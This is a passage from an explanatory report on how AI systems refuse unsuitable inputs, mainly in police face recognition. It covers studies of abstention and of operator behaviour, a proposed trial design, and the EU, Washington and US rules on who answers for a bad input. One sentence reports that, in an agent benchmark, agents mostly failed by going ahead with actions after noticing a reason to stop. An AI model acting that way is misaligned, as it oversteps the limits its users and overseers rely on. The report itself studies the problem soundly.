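| Information missing | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Matter of opinion | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |

These scores are not comparable with GPT-5's 53%, which covers the whole benchmark. The samples also seem to have been small. Pan and colleagues' model declined 92.9% of the opinion questions in this comparison but 69.7% in their main test of the same dataset. Still, all three models answered about a third of the questions that lacked information, the category closest to requests for a diagnosis without an image.

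Refusal is also a problem for agents, which act as well as answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with versions in which it should hold back. In one group of the versions that called for holding back, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 79.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 67.7%. In most failures, the agent had observed the reason to stop but went ahead.

### Putting the operator in the test

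A refusal protects people only if the operator responds to it sensibly. Most evaluations assume that when a system withholds an answer, the operator decides as if there were no system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption with clinicians and software that gave advice on some conditions and withheld it on others. Withholding advice reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more conditions.

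The clinicians may have assumed that a condition was absent when the software did not report it, even though they had first had to confirm that the lack of a report did not mean this. The harm appeared only among clinicians without experience of AI.

The wording of a refusal also matters. In a wildlife conservation task, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) varied whether people were told the system's prediction and whether they were told that it had deferred to them. These choices significantly changed how accurate people's own judgements were.

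Neither study addresses operators who alter a rejected input and try again. Suppose a gate catches 95 of 100 unsuitable pictures, operators edit and resubmit half of those, and half of the edited pictures get through. The system would answer about 29 of the 100 (5 + 95 × 0.5 × 0.5). A gate that stopped 95% of unsuitable pictures in the laboratory would therefore stop about 71% in use, and fewer if operators tried a third time.

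A trial with staged crimes could measure refusal in face searches. Volunteers would walk past a shop camera, and witnesses would describe them to a sketch artist. The testers would add photos of half the volunteers to a gallery of many other consenting people, so they would know the right answer for every search, and nobody would risk arrest.

Police analysts would then work through 20 cases each, including clear stills, very poor stills and sketches. They would have editing software and some other evidence available. The testers would randomly assign each analyst to one of three versions of the search software. The first would answer everything, the second would refuse unsuitable pictures and explain why, and the third would also attach every earlier version of a picture to its results.

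| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What do analysts do after a refusal? | Whether they look for other evidence, find a better picture, edit the old one or give up |
| Do they alter and resubmit pictures? | Every submission, every edit, and how many refused pictures later get through |
| Do final decisions improve? | How often the final report names the right person, the wrong person or nobody |

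The testers should judge the trial by the last row, reporting results separately for suspects who are in the gallery and those who are not. If the second version returns fewer wrong names but analysts accuse just as many wrong people in their reports, the refusals haven't helped. The testers should also count the correct identifications that each version loses.

Such a trial would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong accusations from 30% of cases to 20%, the testers would need about 290 independent decisions per version. But decisions by the same analyst tend to be alike. If each analyst makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 840 decisions per version, or roughly 42 analysts.

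Analysts in a staged trial know that no victim is waiting for an answer, so they may edit and resubmit refused pictures less often than in a real investigation. A police department that adopted the software could check this by comparing its logs of refused and resubmitted pictures with those from the trial.

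## Who is responsible for what goes into the system?

Several people can prevent an unsuitable face search. In the Dillon case, an officer photographed a screen, one sheriff's office ran the search, and another runs the state's face recognition system. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) lists both sheriff's offices, the Jacksonville Beach police and two officers as defendants, but not the company that made the software.

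Washington State puts most of the responsibility for the picture on the police. The European Union divides responsibility between the developer and the operator, and US medical device rules put most of it on the manufacturer.

### Washington's ban on sketch searches

The Washington State Legislature passed a law on government use of face recognition in 2020. Under *RCW 43.386.080 Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking*, police may not use the technology to identify anyone from "a sketch or other manually produced image". They also may not "substantively manipulate" a picture in a way inconsistent with the provider's intended use and training. A search result can't be the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US police need for an arrest.

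Whether the sketch ban covers an AI-generated face probably depends on how it was made. Police in Goodyear had ChatGPT redraw an artist's sketch. Washington police could probably not search with such a picture, because it is still based on a sketch. A face generated from a witness's typed description is a harder case because nobody drew anything. Parabon's DNA portrait is a mixture, since software predicted the face and an artist added the haircut and moustache.

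*Facial Recognition*, a slide presentation by Washington State's privacy office, paraphrases the ban as covering a "sketch or similar image". That wording would more easily include a generated face. It also suits the ban's apparent purpose, because a generated face depends on memory, as a sketch does, and adds invented detail. But the statute itself says "manually produced", which a court could take literally.

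Washington bans sketch searches even when a vendor promotes them. A vendor's promotion could matter for edited photographs, because the limit on editing depends on the provider's intentions. If a vendor supplies a tool for replacing closed eyes and teaches police to use it, a department could argue that replacing the eyes fits the provider's intended use. The vendor would then be helping to decide how much editing the law allows. "Training" is also ambiguous, since it could mean how the developer trained the model or how the vendor trained the police.

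Neither ban covers an unaltered photo of a lookalike. The New York detectives searched with a portrait of Woody Harrelson, which is not a sketch and which they did not need to edit. Washington police could repeat that search without violating either ban, as long as they had other evidence before making an arrest.

According to the state's slides, the law requires vendors to let independent testers measure accuracy across groups defined by characteristics such as race, age and gender. If the testers find material unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to put a plan in place to reduce them. The slides mention no such requirement for different kinds of picture, such as sharp and blurred ones.

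It is hard to tell whether the bans have changed what police do. The section that contains them sets no penalty and does not address whether a court should exclude evidence from a forbidden search. No court appears to have applied either ban.

### Shared duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Both have duties when a system is "high-risk", a category that includes remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage) and many medical devices that use AI.

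The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to write instructions for use. These must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data. Police have searched with sketches for more than a decade, so the provider of a face matcher could hardly call this use unforeseeable. But a warning in the instructions would satisfy this article, even if the software still accepted sketches.

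The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of robustness and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets this as requiring fallback mechanisms, so that someone can detect and control any deviation from intended operation. That goes further than the text, under which robustness "may" be achieved through measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article's rule on inputs designed to cause mistakes covers attacks by unauthorised third parties, not inputs from an authorised user such as a detective with a login.

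A duty to be robust is also hard to test unless somebody specifies which inputs it covers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague a goal, because a model may handle varied data from one field and fail completely on data from another. For a bone-age program, a usable standard might require it to give the right age for an X-ray of a rotated hand and no age for an X-ray of a shoulder. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act.

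The deployer's duties relate more directly to unsuitable inputs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and, to the extent they control the input data, to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. Springlex's annotated copy, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, gives the Act's definition of input data, which is broad enough to include a single probe image.

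"Sufficiently representative" is an odd test for one picture, but "relevant" is a useful one. A detector would not flag Harrelson's portrait as unusual, but a regulator could ask how it was relevant to the man in the pharmacy. Police might answer that the two men looked alike, and a court would have to decide whether one detective's impression was enough to make the portrait relevant.

Advertising matters more under the Act than in Washington. The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, includes what the provider says in promotional and sales materials. A vendor that advertised sketch searches would find it hard to leave sketches out of its accuracy figures, but its customers could more easily argue that a sketch was a relevant input.

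The table gives a likely reading of how each law treats five probe images. Courts have yet to test most of these points.

| Probe image | Washington's law | Article 26 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred still of the suspect | Allowed | Allowed if the instructions accept such quality |
| Witness sketch | Banned | Depends on the instructions and intended purpose |
| Face generated from a typed description | Unclear | Depends on the instructions and intended purpose |
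| Still with a stranger's lips pasted in | Banned unless consistent with the provider's intended use and training | Probably a breach unless the provider supports such edits |
| Unaltered photo of a lookalike | Allowed | Probably a breach, because the photo is not relevant |

Article 26 has further rules for police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They need permission from a court or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". A still from the crime scene would presumably qualify, but a resemblance to an actor probably would not. Police must also document every search in the case file, and they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

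As of December 2026, none of these duties on high-risk systems applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment from July, postponed the three articles without changing their content, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force could therefore use an older face matcher for more than three years before these duties applied to it.

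### Labelled uses of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which can specify the patients and the equipment. For example, in 2018 it authorised the eye-screening software IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and for photographs from one model of camera. FDA rules also require manufacturers of some types of software that analyse medical images to describe the device's inputs and the situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality.

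These limits apply more to the manufacturer than to the doctor. A manufacturer may not promote a device for a use that the FDA has not authorised, but the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their patients for any condition. A doctor who runs an adult X-ray tool on a child is therefore not breaking FDA rules, though a patient harmed by a careless decision could sue for malpractice.

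It is reasonable to give doctors more freedom than detectives over what they enter into a system if the doctors can examine the patient, order another test and ignore a result that makes no sense. The case for this freedom is weaker when a nurse on a night shift relies on a skin classifier because no dermatologist is available.

### Contracts that restrict inputs

A vendor can also restrict inputs through its terms of service, as Parabon did when it prohibited face searches with its portraits. But Parabon can't see what the police do with a portrait once they have it. A company that runs face searches on its own servers receives every probe image, so it could check uploads and suspend customers who break its terms.

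Such terms are still weak protection for a suspect, who is not a party to the contract. The vendor may also be reluctant to punish a paying customer. If the provider states limits on use, Washington's rule on manipulation and the EU's duty to follow instructions partly solve this by giving those limits legal force.

### Arrests based on a match alone

A recent US ruling concerns a detective's reliance on a face recognition match, not his choice of picture. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), detective Ryan Kilmer ran a screenshot from the bank's camera through face recognition software. It returned a booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Osorio's lawsuit alleges that Kilmer settled on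 Osorio without investigating further. Police arrested Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which can shield officials from paying damages. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

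The screenshot was apparently an ordinary one, so *Osorio v. Kilmer* doesn't settle whether police may search with a sketch or an edited face. It could still matter in such a case, because Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if the application had given "a full picture" of his reasons for suspecting Osorio. A full picture would presumably include any edits a detective had made to the face before the search, such as pasting in somebody else's eyes.

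However, courts may accept weak corroboration. In 2025, another federal judge dismissed a suit that a woman named Woodruff had brought against a Detroit officer, and her lawyer planned to appeal. Police had run petrol station video through face recognition and then put Woodruff's photo in a lineup, where a carjacking victim picked her (Insurance Journal, 2025). A lineup built around a search result can repeat the search's mistake, so requiring corroboration protects people only if the other evidence is independent. Detroit police now have a policy against arrests based solely on face recognition or on lineups generated from it.

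Officers can also ignore a department's sound rule. In a Nevada case, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there was none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

### Telling the defence about edits

A defendant can't challenge an edited probe image without knowing that it exists. Washington requires agencies to give criminal defendants timely notice that they used face recognition, but agencies can give that notice without disclosing that somebody edited the suspect's mouth in the image before the search.

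A New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police had identified a robbery suspect with a face search by the NYPD, and the defence asked for details of the software and the search, including the original probe image, any edited copies and a list of the edits. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that the defence needed the information to test how reliable the search was. The court did not require proof that anyone had edited the picture, which is sensible, since a defendant usually can't prove this without seeing the files.

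In *Lynch v. State* (2018), prosecutors had not given Willie Lynch the photos of the other candidates from the search that led to him. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction because he could not show that those candidates resembled him, although he had never seen their photos.

With the original and edited pictures, a defence expert could repeat the search and check whether the defendant appeared in the results only after the edit. But this check would come after the arrest, and a defendant who pleads guilty early may never benefit from it.

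### What a legal rule adds to a refusal

A system that refuses an input can prevent the search without anyone having to discover a mistake or hire a lawyer, but it can't compensate people for harm. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes a $200,000 settlement from a Louisiana sheriff's office for Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail after a false match. Detroit paid $300,000 to a man police had wrongly accused of shoplifting.

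Payments like these can also change what police consider an acceptable risk. In the earlier Chow's rule example, a wrong name did 2 units of harm to the police and 18 to the person they arrested, while a refusal did 1 unit of harm. Police who counted only harm to themselves would accept a 50% chance of error. If they had to compensate every victim in full, they would accept only 5%. If one victim in ten received full compensation, the police would expect to bear 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 units for each wrong name and would accept an error risk of up to 1/3.8, or 26%. The effect on an individual detective may be smaller still, because the city or its insurer often pays.

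A legal ban on sketch searches also applies to every program the police use, so a detective can't avoid it by switching to another face matcher when one rejects the sketch. And the law can require a link between the picture and the crime, which software can't infer from a lookalike's face.

Enforcing any of these rules depends on records, which software can create automatically. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but that may be too short. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 for an incident in November 2023. A department that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the record of the search before he knew the search had happened. The Act's separate duty to document each search in the police file would help more than the log requirement if the file had to include the submitted picture and every earlier version of it.
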